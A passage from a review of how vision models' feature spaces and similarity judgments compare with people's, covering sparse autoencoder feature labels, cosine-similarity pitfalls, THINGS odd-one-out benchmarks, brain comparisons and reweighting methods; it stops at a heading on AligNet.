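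Sparse autoencoders search for features without a second encoder. They rebuild a representation z from a long list of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

z ≈ s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ + b

Here b is a constant vector, and each s is the strength of one feature. Nearly all of these strengths are zero. To name a feature, a person or a language model looks at the images in which the feature is strongest and describes what they have in common. Researchers often use the same method to name dimensions derived from odd-one-out choices.

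People find images that strongly activate a learned direction more consistent than those that strongly activate a single unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* using matrix factorisation, a related method that builds representations from non-negative parts. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit or a learned direction and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. For ResNet-50, they were right 85.1% of the time for learned directions and 76.2% for single units, while guessing would give 50%.

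In an earlier version of the experiment, people could sometimes work out the answer from the category of an image, for example by ruling out a monkey. Colin and colleagues therefore matched the categories across the two groups of images, which they considered only a partial solution. The experiment also tests only whether people can recognise a pattern, so it doesn't show whether they describe it correctly.

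A consistent set of images can easily suggest the wrong label. If most photographs of thin branches also contain a bird, the top images for a branch feature will mostly show birds too. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues found this problem in the image encoder of Google's Gemma 3 in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). They compared labels based on top images with labels from a method that doesn't use them, and examined the 300 features for which the two methods' accuracy at locating the feature differed most. For 125 of these, the label based on top images described an animal, while the other method's label described the background.

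Those top images had coloured overlays showing where the feature was active. Hiding the inactive parts instead reduced the number of such errors to 23. But even the active part of an image can mislead, because vision transformers pass information between distant patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a feature for "despair" that was most active on a patch of floor. They traced its activity back through the network to spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture.

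Han and colleagues inspected 100 features in each layer of a version of CLIP. Features whose active patch was in a different place from the cause of the activation were rare in early layers but made up about 14% of those in layer 22. The researchers identified these features by eye, so the figure is approximate.

### Testing a label by intervening

Researchers can test a label by changing the image. Replacing the lips and eyes in photographs showed what the lipstick detector relied on, and the baseball test used the same approach. Han and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches of the original image one at a time. The feature recovered faster when they started with the patches they had identified as its cause than when they started with those where it was most active.

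Another test is to activate the feature artificially on a blank image. Ferrando and colleagues gave a model a plain white image, added a multiple of one feature's direction to the encoder's representation at every position, and asked the attached language model to describe the image. If it describes thin branches, the feature probably represents branches, since the image contains no bird that could confound the result.

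To check these labels, Ferrando and colleagues had an image generator draw each one. They scored each method by the probability that a drawing activated the feature more strongly than a randomly chosen photograph did, which would be 0.5 for a useless label. For Gemma 3, the blank-image method scored 0.675, top images with overlays scored 0.791, and switching the feature on while also showing the top images scored 0.838. Using a blank image removes one source of error, but the resulting labels are less accurate overall. Labels improved with larger language models.

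Researchers can also remove a feature. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) does this with image pairs from *Eyes Wide Shut?* to investigate why models that combine images and text miss a difference between the two images. In one case, the researchers needed two rounds to remove the features related to sitting.

A more systematic check uses pictures in which people have already marked the properties. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features with annotated bird photographs and everyday scenes. They scored each match by

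F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of pictures activating the feature that have the property, and recall is the share of pictures with the property that activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active in 50 pictures, 40 of which show a striped belly, and the collection has 80 pictures of striped bellies in total. Precision is then 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F₁ is about 0.62. Since an autoencoder may split one property across several features, the researchers also matched properties with groups of up to three features.

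A good match could still come from a property that usually occurs with the annotated one. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one property, such as a bird with a plain or a spotted breast, and checked the pairs by hand. They then calculated

response score = average change in features for the added property − average change in features for the removed property

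A feature or group counts as 1 when active and 0 when not. Suppose the features for "spotted" switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and off in 5, while those for "plain" switch off in 40 and on in 10. The average changes are 0.55 and −0.30, so the score, which is the difference between them, is 0.85 out of a possible 2.

For one common type of autoencoder, matches with the bird annotations improved as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the response score peaked early and then fell sharply. With more features, a good match is more likely to occur by coincidence or through a related property. Some older quality measures didn't reliably distinguish trained autoencoders from untrained ones, and one was higher for the untrained ones.

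Annotations make these checks more objective, but they cover only the properties that annotators thought to mark. Unexpected associations are likely to involve other properties, so annotations are better for testing proposed labels than for finding new associations.

### The same predictions with different cosines

Several of these searches use cosine similarity, which can itself cause errors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for simple linear models of the kind that recommend films. If X is a table of which users chose which items, the model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row per item. The dot product of a user's vector (a row of XA) and an item's vector (a row of B) is the user's predicted interest in that item.

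One common training method minimises

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

where the double bars with a square mean the sum of all the squared entries, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large values. Both terms depend only on the product ABᵀ. If D is a table with positive numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, we can replace A by AD and B by BD⁻¹:

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

The predictions and the training score stay the same, but the cosines between items can change. Here is an invented example with one user and two items:

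| Change to the item vectors | User | First item | Second item | Predicted interest | Cosine between items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| First number tripled | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Second number tripled | (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) | (1, −3) | 3 and 1 | −0.8 |

In the most extreme case, the model has as many dimensions as there are items. The best product then has the form VSVᵀ, where S is a diagonal matrix and the rows of V have length one and are at right angles to each other. Training does not determine how to divide S between A and B. If we put all of it into A, then B = V, and the matrix of cosines between items is VVᵀ, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each item is then similar only to itself, though the model makes the same recommendations as before.

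Models normally have far fewer dimensions than items, so Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups, with 50 dimensions. Three reasonable choices of scale produced very different cosine similarities. The problem disappears if training penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately, because stretching one set then raises its penalty. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

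### Does normalised training solve the problem?

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this result but attributes it to the training rather than to cosine similarity. If training requires every item vector to have length one, most rescalings are ruled out because they would change those lengths. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because cosine similarity already ignores length and the rescaling has already changed the angles.

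The proof requires the items to be varied enough, but Bouhsine doesn't state precisely how varied. For example, if the only two items are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives about (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both vectors still have length one, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. Such exceptions should be rare with many different items, so the argument works for most practical purposes.

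CLIP, one of Bouhsine's examples of a model trained with normalised vectors, gives cosines above 0.95 to pairs of images whose differences people notice at once. Normalised training can make the cosine well defined, but the model may still weight features differently from people. Normalisation also fixes the scale only where it is applied during training, usually in the final representation and not in the earlier layers that many researchers study.

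Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, treats the problem as a general matter of choosing a metric. Multiplying a representation by an invertible table D and undoing this in the next step, as Braun and colleagues did to draw their elephant, changes the cosine between two vectors u and v to

uᵀGv / (√(uᵀGu) × √(vᵀGv)), where G = DᵀD

Choosing coordinates therefore means choosing G, which plays the same role as the learned metric WᵀW. In ordinary cosine similarity, G is the identity matrix.

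Cain applied such changes to a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its predictions stayed the same, but the cosines changed by 0.13 on average. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, so about 8.4 of the ten neighbours stayed the same. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the cosines changed by only 0.05, but the overlap was again 0.72.

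Cain made these changes by hand, so they show how much the cosines could vary, not how arbitrary they are after ordinary training. One possible standard is whitening, which rescales the representation until it varies equally in every direction. But this also evens out differences in weight that training may have produced for a reason, and studies of associations often aim to measure those differences.

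### When easy properties hide the others

Even with an agreed metric, comparisons between networks can miss much of what they compute. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) return to the networks that learned an easy and a hard property equally well. In one example, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last inner layer and the hard one about 5%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, therefore showed clear groups for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

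Representational similarity analysis has the same problem. It lists the similarities between all pairs of items in one system, does the same for another system, and correlates the two lists. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a difference in the easy property adds 2.4 to the squared distance and a difference in the hard one adds 0.4. If each property is true of half the items, independently of the others, and nothing else affects the distances, the correlations between two systems are as follows:

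| What the two systems have in common | Correlation of their squared distances |
|---|---|
| The same easy property, different hard ones | 0.97 |
| The same hard property, different easy ones | 0.03 |

Each pair of systems shares one of its two properties, but the first pair looks almost identical and the second almost unrelated.

A network trained on both an easy and a hard property formed representations very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy property, and very different from those of networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property weren't even particularly similar to each other. There are several ways to compute a hard property, so two networks may do the same job with different representations.

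This also affects comparisons with brains. Neuroscientists often measure how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, and treat that as the upper limit for a model. But the activity that one brain fails to predict in another may include important computations that the two carry out differently, not just noise. In one of the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, networks trained on several hard tasks resembled networks trained on several easy tasks more than they resembled each other, even though the easy-task networks couldn't do the hard tasks at all.

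## How closely do models agree with people, and is the gap closing?

Most figures for how closely image models agree with people come from THINGS, a collection of pictures covering 1,854 kinds of object with concrete English names, such as aardvark, ambulance and bed. People have answered 4.7 million odd-one-out questions about these objects, with one picture representing each kind. Hebart and colleagues used an earlier set of 1.46 million answers to derive 49 dimensions of human similarity judgments.

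No model can match all of these answers, because people often disagree. Suppose people split 80%, 10% and 10% over the three pictures in one question, and 40%, 35% and 25% in another. A model that always gives the most popular answer matches 60% of the answers on average, and no model can do better. To measure this limit, Hebart and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 questions and found a human agreement ceiling of 67.22%, give or take about one percentage point. Guessing gives 33.3%, so a score of 60% is nearly four fifths of the way from guessing to that ceiling.

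### What raises a model's score

In 2022, Muttenthaler and colleagues scored a wide range of image models against the 1.46 million answers. The training objective and training data affected the scores much more than model size or architecture, which made little difference. To separate these factors, the researchers compared models that differed in only one respect. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives had quite different scores. Networks with the same objective but different architectures scored about the same, though some were much better than others at labelling ImageNet photographs.

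Among networks trained without labels, those trained to push different photographs apart agreed more with people. SimCLR and a similar method, MoCo-v2, do this and also bring altered versions of the same photograph together. Barlow Twins, SwAV and VICReg only bring altered versions together, and they agreed less with people, although they were better at labelling ImageNet photographs.

Larger and more varied training data also helped. The best models were trained on either captioned images or JFT-3B, a private Google collection of labelled photographs. After a linear adjustment fitted to human answers, they all scored between 60% and 61.5% on objects not used in the fitting, higher than models trained only on ImageNet. But scores differed little across captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data of the same kind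 would close the gap. For comparison, a program that gives each object a list of numbers fitted directly to people's choices, without using the pictures, reaches about 64%.

Networks trained on EcoSet, an image collection designed partly to bring networks closer to human perception, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet did.

The models represented animals and food much as people do, but matched people less closely on objects related to sport or royalty. On questions that people answer very consistently, the models trained on captions or JFT-3B made almost no mistakes, while ImageNet models made many. So the best models of 2022 seem to have made mistakes mainly on questions that people also disagree about.

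### The same choice for different reasons

An agreement score doesn't show which properties a model and a person each relied on. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2017) made an early attempt to find out in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*. They asked 16 people to arrange 92 pictures on a screen with similar objects close together. All but one said afterwards they had grouped the pictures by category, and most had used shape and colour within the groups.

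Other volunteers described the same pictures, using category words such as "animal" and visible features such as "eye". The last layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 predicted the arrangements better than most of the lists of visible features, but the list of category words predicted them better than any layer of either network. This result suggests what the networks lacked, but it doesn't show how a program could compute it, because the category words came from people who had seen the pictures.

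Mahner and colleagues compared model and human choices more directly by treating VGG-16 as another participant. They used the same method to find a small set of dimensions that would predict the network's 20 million simulated choices and another set that would predict the 4.7 million human choices. The method required 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Two raters who did not know which dimensions came from the network then classified each as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. They agreed about 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

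Semantic dimensions clearly dominated in people, and only a few were mixed. Far more of the network's dimensions were visual or mixed. The same was true of four other networks, though the difference was smaller for one of them, a version of CLIP.

Mahner and colleagues tested whether the raters' own habits could have produced this result by trying to predict each dimension from vectors for the objects' names, which came from text alone. These vectors predicted the dimensions rated semantic better than those rated visual, as they should if the ratings were sound. The researchers also tested whether the instructions mattered, since people were told to focus on the object, whereas a network processes the whole picture. On 300 of the questions, new participants who were asked to consider the whole picture agreed with people who focused on the object about as closely as those people agreed with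 each other.

The researchers also altered pictures to check whether the network's dimensions meant what their labels suggested. To score new pictures, they fitted a linear formula that predicted each dimension from VGG-16's second-to-last layer. They then turned a white toilet black, made a set of bottles more curved and changed the background of a picture of a manhole. The scores on the relevant dimensions mostly rose or fell as expected. Heat maps and generated pictures also supported the labels.

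Yet comparing the network directly with people revealed differences that these checks had missed. One of the network's dimensions seemed to stand for animals, but some animals scored very low on it, while cages, mesh and some natural objects scored high. Cages and animals may often appear in the same photographs, but the comparison doesn't show whether this caused the link. A dimension for string-like things also included objects that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved. The best-matched pairs of dimensions correlated at 0.80 across objects, while the two full similarity tables correlated at 0.55.

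Mahner and colleagues took 10 million sets of three pictures and removed one dimension at a time to see how much the predicted odd-one-out choice changed. Semantic dimensions mattered most for people, and visual or mixed ones for VGG-16. People and the network often made the same choice based on different dimensions, which a score that counts only matching answers does not detect. For example, a birthday cake can be the odd one out next to a tapir and a sheep because it isn't an animal or because it has no fur.

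### Predicting human scores from a network

Researchers have also predicted human similarity scores from network representations, with correlations of up to 0.898. Their method explains why this result and the difference that Mahner and colleagues found can both be right, although they seem to conflict.

The researchers fitted a linear formula that predicts an object's value on each of Hebart and colleagues' 49 dimensions from a network's representation. They then calculated similarities from these predicted values instead of the network's own distances. They tried 53 networks, and the best were all versions of CLIP. The figure of 0.898 comes from a combination of the eight best networks, tested on 48 new pictures. On pictures from three earlier studies, some of which had used other similarity tasks, the correlation reached 0.843.

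The formula uses human data to set the weight of each part of the representation. In the fox example, a network that gives colour a weight of 4 and kind a weight of 1 still records kind correctly, so the formula can give it more weight. For 52 of the 53 networks, this method predicted the human scores better than the network's own similarities did. The high correlation is therefore evidence that networks contain the information people use, but not that they weight it as people do.

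The correlation of 0.898 also cannot be compared with the 67% ceiling, which applies to single answers. The correlation is with scores that combine many people's answers, which evens out much of their disagreement. When volunteers rated the pictures on the same 49 dimensions, the similarities based on their ratings had correlations of 0.804 and 0.838 on the two sets of 48 pictures, so the networks did at least as well as the volunteers.

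The method works much less well within a single category. On sets limited to one of five categories, such as furniture or fruit, the highest correlation was 0.541. The 49 dimensions come from comparisons between very different objects, so they contain little information about what makes some chairs more alike than others.

### The case for convergence

If networks already contain most of the information that people use, better networks might also weight it as people do. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend towards the same representation. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, explains that the idea is appealing because a dense enough sample of the world may be compatible with only one arrangement of the things in it, whereas a small or unrepresentative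 sample leaves each network with its own blind spots. Huh and colleagues also speculated that the brain's visual representations have the same arrangement.

Some evidence comes from matching words with pictures without captions. Suppose "truck" lies far from both "cat" and "dog" in a language model, and one group of pictures lies far from two others in an image model. The distant group probably shows trucks. With more words and groups, a program can match more pairs this way.

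Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, describe how Schnaus and colleagues applied this method to language and vision models. With ten classes, the names can be paired with the groups of pictures in 3,628,800 ways, few enough to check them all, and the best pairing was up to 100% correct. A classifier built on the same principle, without labelled pictures, was right 51.1% of the time on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

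Such results show that models resemble each other, not that they resemble people. For example, most vision models agree that the cat is the odd one out among the cat, the fox and the starfish. Testing whether models resemble people requires human judgments.

In a 2025 study, which Ramidi and Scharp also describe, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5, a language model, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images, answer odd-one-out questions about a set of 1,854 objects. They derived 66 dimensions from each model's answers. People could easily interpret these dimensions, some of which were semantic, such as being an animal, and others visual, such as having a fine-grained pattern. The dimensions closely matched those derived from human answers, and also matched activity in brain areas that respond strongly to faces or places. Both models are now several generations old, so this kind of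 agreement did not require the newest systems.

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, tested newer models on 360 pictures of rocks, twelve from each of 30 types. They asked vision-language models, which combine images and text, to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. For CLIP and an image classifier, they used the distances between vectors instead. They turned each set of similarities into an eight-dimensional space and rotated it to match the human one as closely as possible.

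They also used each space with Nosofsky's model to predict how people sorted 120 rocks into ten types. The model predicts that people will probably put a rock in the type whose known examples are most similar to it. The table gives each space's correlations with the human dimensions, then the share of the variation in people's sorting that the space explained.

| Source of the similarities | Lightness | Red or green hue | Average of eight dimensions | Sorting explained |
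|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | | | | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 55.0% |

GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's sorting of rocks better than people's own similarity ratings did. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, so the human similarity space was very noisy, and Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings were a cleaner measure of the same thing. Adding five more rated properties and a separate attention weight for each dimension also narrowed the gaps. The human space then explained 92.1% of the variation in people's sorting, GPT-4o's explained 92.8%, and even ResNet-50's explained 84.0%.

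Rocks are also an easy case in that they are all the same broad kind of thing, and people judge their similarity mostly by surface properties such as lightness, grain size and shininess. The test therefore shows that these models can weight surface properties much as people do, but it can't show whether they give enough weight to the fact that something is an animal.

Both studies also prompted the models for similarity judgments. A model trained on many descriptions of what people find alike may give human-like answers even if its internal distances are not human-like. A model rating a pair can also compare the two pictures directly, whereas vector distances come from processing each picture separately. Sanders and colleagues consider this a likely reason the models that gave ratings did better than CLIP and ResNet-50.

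Ramidi and Scharp accept that independently trained systems share a good deal of structure, but they reject the claim that it reflects a fundamental level of reality. The structure could instead come from the training methods, from how human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data originate. The objection is reasonable because, by Watanabe's theorem, some things can be more alike than others only if some properties count for more than others. People chose what to write about and photograph, so models trained on that text and those photographs may have learned how much weight people give to different properties, as well as facts about the world.

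### The case against

Comparisons with brains suggest a different trend. In the early years of deep learning, networks that labelled photographs more accurately also better predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this relationship reversed at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. At that point, the best networks explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks explained less.

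The same reversal appeared in recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural photographs. Linsley and colleagues compared these recordings with hundreds of networks, of which 111 labelled photographs about as accurately as people and four more accurately. EVA-02, a 2023 network from the most accurate family, fit the neurons only as well as MobileNetV3, which dates from 2019. Less accurate networks tended to fit better when they were trained on larger datasets, but neither training data, architecture nor parameter count explained the differences in fit among the more accurate ones.

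A third comparison used people instead of monkeys. Players of an online game highlighted the parts of a photograph that helped identify the object. The researchers compared these with the pixels that most influenced each network's answer. The closest match was a ResNet-50 trained to resist small alterations, which captured about half of the variation in what players highlighted. More accurate networks matched people less well and relied more on other clues, such as background textures.

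These findings don't directly contradict the evidence for convergence, because two systems can give more similar answers without reaching them in more similar ways, as with the tapir, the sheep and the cake. Mineault cites a 2025 finding by Gokce and Schrimpf that networks' behaviour keeps becoming more human-like with more training data, while their fit to neurons levels off. Linsley and colleagues also note that networks' errors in recognising objects have become more like people's.

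A weaker fit to neurons is also harder to interpret than a lower score on similarity questions. The researchers predicted each neuron's response from many network units using a linear formula, which can correct for some differences in how heavily properties are weighted. But they usually compressed the network's activity into fewer dimensions first, which could remove properties that the network represents only weakly. A poor fit could therefore mean that the network lacks a property or that it gives the property too little weight.

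Muzellec and Kar (2026), as Mineault recounts, tried to predict a network's units from brain activity. This was harder than predicting neurons from the network, and some units seemed to have no counterpart in the brain recordings. Any recording covers only a small share of the neurons in an area, which might explain part of the difference, but not why brain activity better predicted networks trained to resist small alterations to their inputs. Mineault suggests that ordinary networks pick up many fragile features like the faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found.

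He also considers Chen and Bonner (2025), who found a few dimensions that brains share with networks of different designs. This seems to support convergence, but their method mainly detects directions in which representations vary a lot. It could therefore miss many weaker dimensions that only the network has, just as similar methods missed the hard properties in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

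On current evidence, models' answers are getting closer to people's, especially when the models combine images with text. The internal representations of image classifiers show no similar sign of converging on those of primates. Mineault points out that networks have explained about half of the variation in primate neurons' responses for around ten years.

### What monkeys have in common with image models

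Human similarity judgments also depend on language and culture, which an image classifier encounters only through its labels. In people, the influence of language and culture is hard to separate from that of vision, but monkeys have similar vision without human language or culture. In *A battery of image classification challenges*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three monkeys to sort pictures into two groups by touching a screen, in more than ten tasks and about 315,000 trials.

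The monkeys had to infer each rule from examples. Wang (2026) explains in *How monkeys carve up the visual world* that a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other could mean "birds and fish" or "things that fly and things that swim". A penguin distinguishes the two rules because it is a bird that swims. Testing a learner on new pictures therefore reveals which rule it has inferred, which its accuracy on the training pictures doesn't show.

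The monkeys learned common distinctions, such as animate versus inanimate, within two or three days and applied them to new pictures, including kinds of object absent from training. They could also distinguish indoor from outdoor scenes and large from small objects. When the researchers assigned pictures to groups at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and sorted new pictures poorly. They also failed to extend a distinction between objects from Eastern and Western cultures, which people found easy.

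Across all the tasks, the monkeys' choices were most like those of networks trained only on images, while people's choices were closer to those of networks trained to match images with language. This suggests that part of the gap between people and image classifiers comes from knowledge that pictures alone do not provide.

However, language can't be the whole explanation. The monkeys separated animate from inanimate things without language, so pictures contain enough information for at least one broad distinction that people weight heavily. Wang points out that the monkeys may have used visual patterns without understanding what it means to be alive, but the same could be true of a network. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, CLIP still relied more on visual properties than people did, even though it had learned from captions. In the tests by Muttenthaler and colleagues, the model trained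 on JFT-3B did about as well as those trained on captions, although its labels contained much less language.

None of these results measures how much of the gap is due to language and culture. A reviewer of the monkey study noted that it is unclear whether monkeys and people applied the same rules, and how much the monkeys had learned general rules rather than particular pictures. Zhang and colleagues plan to check whether the pictures monkeys get wrong also slow people down, as they should if both follow the same rule. Monkeys also differ from people in much more than language. Wang asks, for example, whether monkeys with richer experience could learn the cultural distinction that these three missed.

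### When people see a link and models do not

Monkeys often do well on tasks they can solve by appearance but struggle to recognise abstract relations, and image models have a similar weakness. People can see that photographs of a match burning down and a banana ripening are alike because both show change over time, even though the objects look almost nothing alike and belong to different categories. *Relational Visual Similarity* (Nguyen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common measures of image similarity capture this kind of likeness.

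Nguyen and colleagues chose 1,000 pictures and used several similarity measures to find the closest match for each in a collection of about 28,000. GPT-4o then scored each pair from 0 to 10 for how well the relations in the two pictures matched. The average score was 4.56 for LPIPS (a measure of visual resemblance), 5.14 for DINO (a network trained on images without labels) and 5.91 for CLIP. The researchers conclude that these measures fail to capture relational similarity.

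That claim is somewhat too strong, since scores near the middle of the scale suggest that the measures found partial matches. Some pictures may also have had no good match in the collection, and the scores came from a language model, so they may differ from how people would judge the relations. The ranking still makes sense because captions sometimes describe what is happening in a picture as well as what it contains.

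To build a better measure, Nguyen and colleagues used captions that describe a relation without naming the objects. A caption for the burning matches might describe the "transformation of" some subject over time. They found these captions hard to write for a single picture because it was unclear which details mattered. The relation became obvious when several pictures that shared it appeared together, so they collected 532 groups of two to ten pictures and had a language model write one caption for each group, which people then checked. Comparison similarly affected how people read Medin and colleagues' ambiguous figures.

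A second model learned from these groups to write captions for about 115,000 pictures. The researchers then trained a combined image and text model to give each picture a vector close to its caption's vector, so that pictures with similar captions would end up close together. They found that image-only networks were not good enough for this, even after further training. Recognising that a match and a banana are both changing requires knowledge of burning and ripening, which the language part of a combined model can supply.

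The THINGS questions hardly test this ability. Each picture shows mainly one object, and a person chooses among only three pictures, so there are few relations to compare. A model could reach the human agreement ceiling on THINGS and still place the burning match far from the ripening banana.

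## Can a model be brought into line with human judgments?

Image models seem to contain much of the information that people use to judge similarity but weight it differently. If so, the simplest remedy is to keep the representation and change only how its features are weighted. Researchers have tried this with increasingly flexible weightings, and more recently they have retrained whole networks on human-like judgments.

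### Changing the weights

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018), in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, gave each unit one adjustable weight. They had people rate the similarity of every pair of photographs in six sets of 120. Five of the sets each showed one kind of thing, such as animals or furniture, and the sixth was mixed. If fᵢₖ is the value of unit k for image i and wₖ is the weight of that unit, the predicted similarity of images i and j is

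sᵢⱼ = w₁fᵢ₁fⱼ₁ + w₂fᵢ₂fⱼ₂ + … + wₙfᵢₙfⱼₙ

With every weight at 1, this is the ordinary dot product. The researchers then adjusted the weights to fit the ratings. The table gives the share of the variation in people's ratings that the best network, VGG, explained:

| Set | Original weights | Fitted weights, new pairs | Fitted weights, new images | Reliability of the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
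| Animals | 58% | 84% | 74% | 90% |
| Cars | 51% | 79% | 58% | 83% |
| Fruit | 27% | 53% | 36% | 57% |
| Furniture | 19% | 67% | 35% | 65% |
| Vegetables | 27% | 52% | 35% | 62% |
| Mixed | 37% | 72% | 54% | 70% |

The fitted weights did about as well on new pairs as the reliability of the ratings allows, but the images in those pairs had also appeared in other pairs used for fitting. With entirely new images, the average rose only from 37% to 49%, so much of the improvement was specific to the images in the sample.

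Peterson and colleagues also tested the weights without using ratings. They grouped new photographs by the network's similarities, before and after reweighting, and had people learn the groups by trial and error. People learned the groups based on reweighted similarities more easily.

Weights fitted to one category worked badly for others. Those fitted to animals explained only 2% of the variation for furniture, compared with 19% for the original weights. One possible reason is that people attend to different properties when they compare chairs than when they compare animals, as in Nosofsky's model. Another is that 120 pictures of animals provide little information about thousands of weights. When the researchers fitted one set of weights to all six sets of pictures, the variation explained rose from 30% to 60%.

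### Why one weight per unit is not enough

A single unit need not correspond to a single property, which limits what this method can do. Suppose a network records the fox, the cat and the starfish with two units, one equal to kind + colour and the other to kind − colour. If the units have weights a and b, the squared distance is

a(dₖ + d_c)² + b(dₖ − d_c)² = (a + b)(dₖ² + d_c²) + 2(a − b)dₖd_c

where dₖ is the difference in kind and d_c the difference in colour. Both properties have the weight a + b, whatever a and b are. The fox therefore stays equally far from the cat and the starfish, and no choice of weights makes the starfish the odd one out. To give kind more weight than colour, we have to mix the two units as well as stretch them.

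Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020), in *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, allowed such mixing by replacing the list of weights with a full table W:

sᵢⱼ = zᵢᵀWzⱼ

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the network's representations of the two images. The test used photographs of 16 bird species. People saw one bird and chose which of two others was more like it. VGG-16's original representation predicted 67.8% of these choices, the method of Peterson and colleagues 78.0%, and the best version of the new method 90.3%.

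The best version also let one bird be more similar to a second than the second was to the first, in line with Tversky's findings about countries. Predictions were less accurate for photographs left out of the fitting, which is unsurprising because the largest tables had nearly 17 million entries, fitted to about 90,000 choices.

A linear transformation like this can stretch, shrink and mix the dimensions of a representation, but it can't add a distinction that the representation lacks. Its success on new images therefore suggests that the original representation already contains much of the human similarity ordering.

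### When the wrong model fits best

It is harder to tell from such a fit which network is most like people. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this by simulating experiments in which they knew the right answer. They fitted 20 image models to the THINGS odd-one-out choices, each with its own full table of weights. They then used one fitted model to generate artificial choices as inconsistent as people's, refitted all 20 models to these choices, and checked whether the model that had generated them was the best at predicting new ones.

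With a few thousand choices, the model that had generated the data won less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. With 4.2 million choices, it still won less than 80% of the time. One version of CLIP often won when another model had generated the data. Limiting every model to 500 dimensions, so that their tables were the same size, did not help.

Models whose distances had to change a lot to fit the human choices were harder to identify afterwards, because the transformation had removed much of what made them distinctive. Less flexible transformations made the models easier to tell apart but predicted human choices less well. Avitan and Golan suggest testing models on images chosen so that the models' predictions differ.

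The objection undermines rankings of fitted models, but not the claim that networks contain information about human similarity judgments, since a fitted model still has to predict choices about new images. Moreover, in a real experiment the choices come from a human mind, which is not among the candidate models.

### Keeping the finer distinctions

Fitting a model to human choices can also make it worse at other tasks. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, transformed the representations of a large CLIP model to match the THINGS choices. The model's agreement with people rose from 46.7% to 60.1%, but its average accuracy on new categories, with five examples of each to learn from, fell from 67.7% to 47.6%. Only 12.2% of the test images kept the same nearest neighbour.

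THINGS questions mostly compare very different objects, so telling dog breeds apart does little to improve a model's fit to them. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing how similar each image was to its close neighbours. With this penalty, 76.3% of images kept their nearest neighbour, and agreement with people was still 60.1%. Accuracy at learning from five examples rose to 69.9%, slightly above the original model's.

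Muttenthaler and colleagues also fitted the transformation to deliberately wrong choices, to check that the human judgments were responsible for any improvement. This either changed nothing or made the model considerably worse. For networks trained only on ImageNet, even the correct choices helped little. The researchers suspect that these networks may lack some of the concepts people use to organise objects. If so, reweighting could not supply the missing concepts.

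### AligNet: teacher, labels, students

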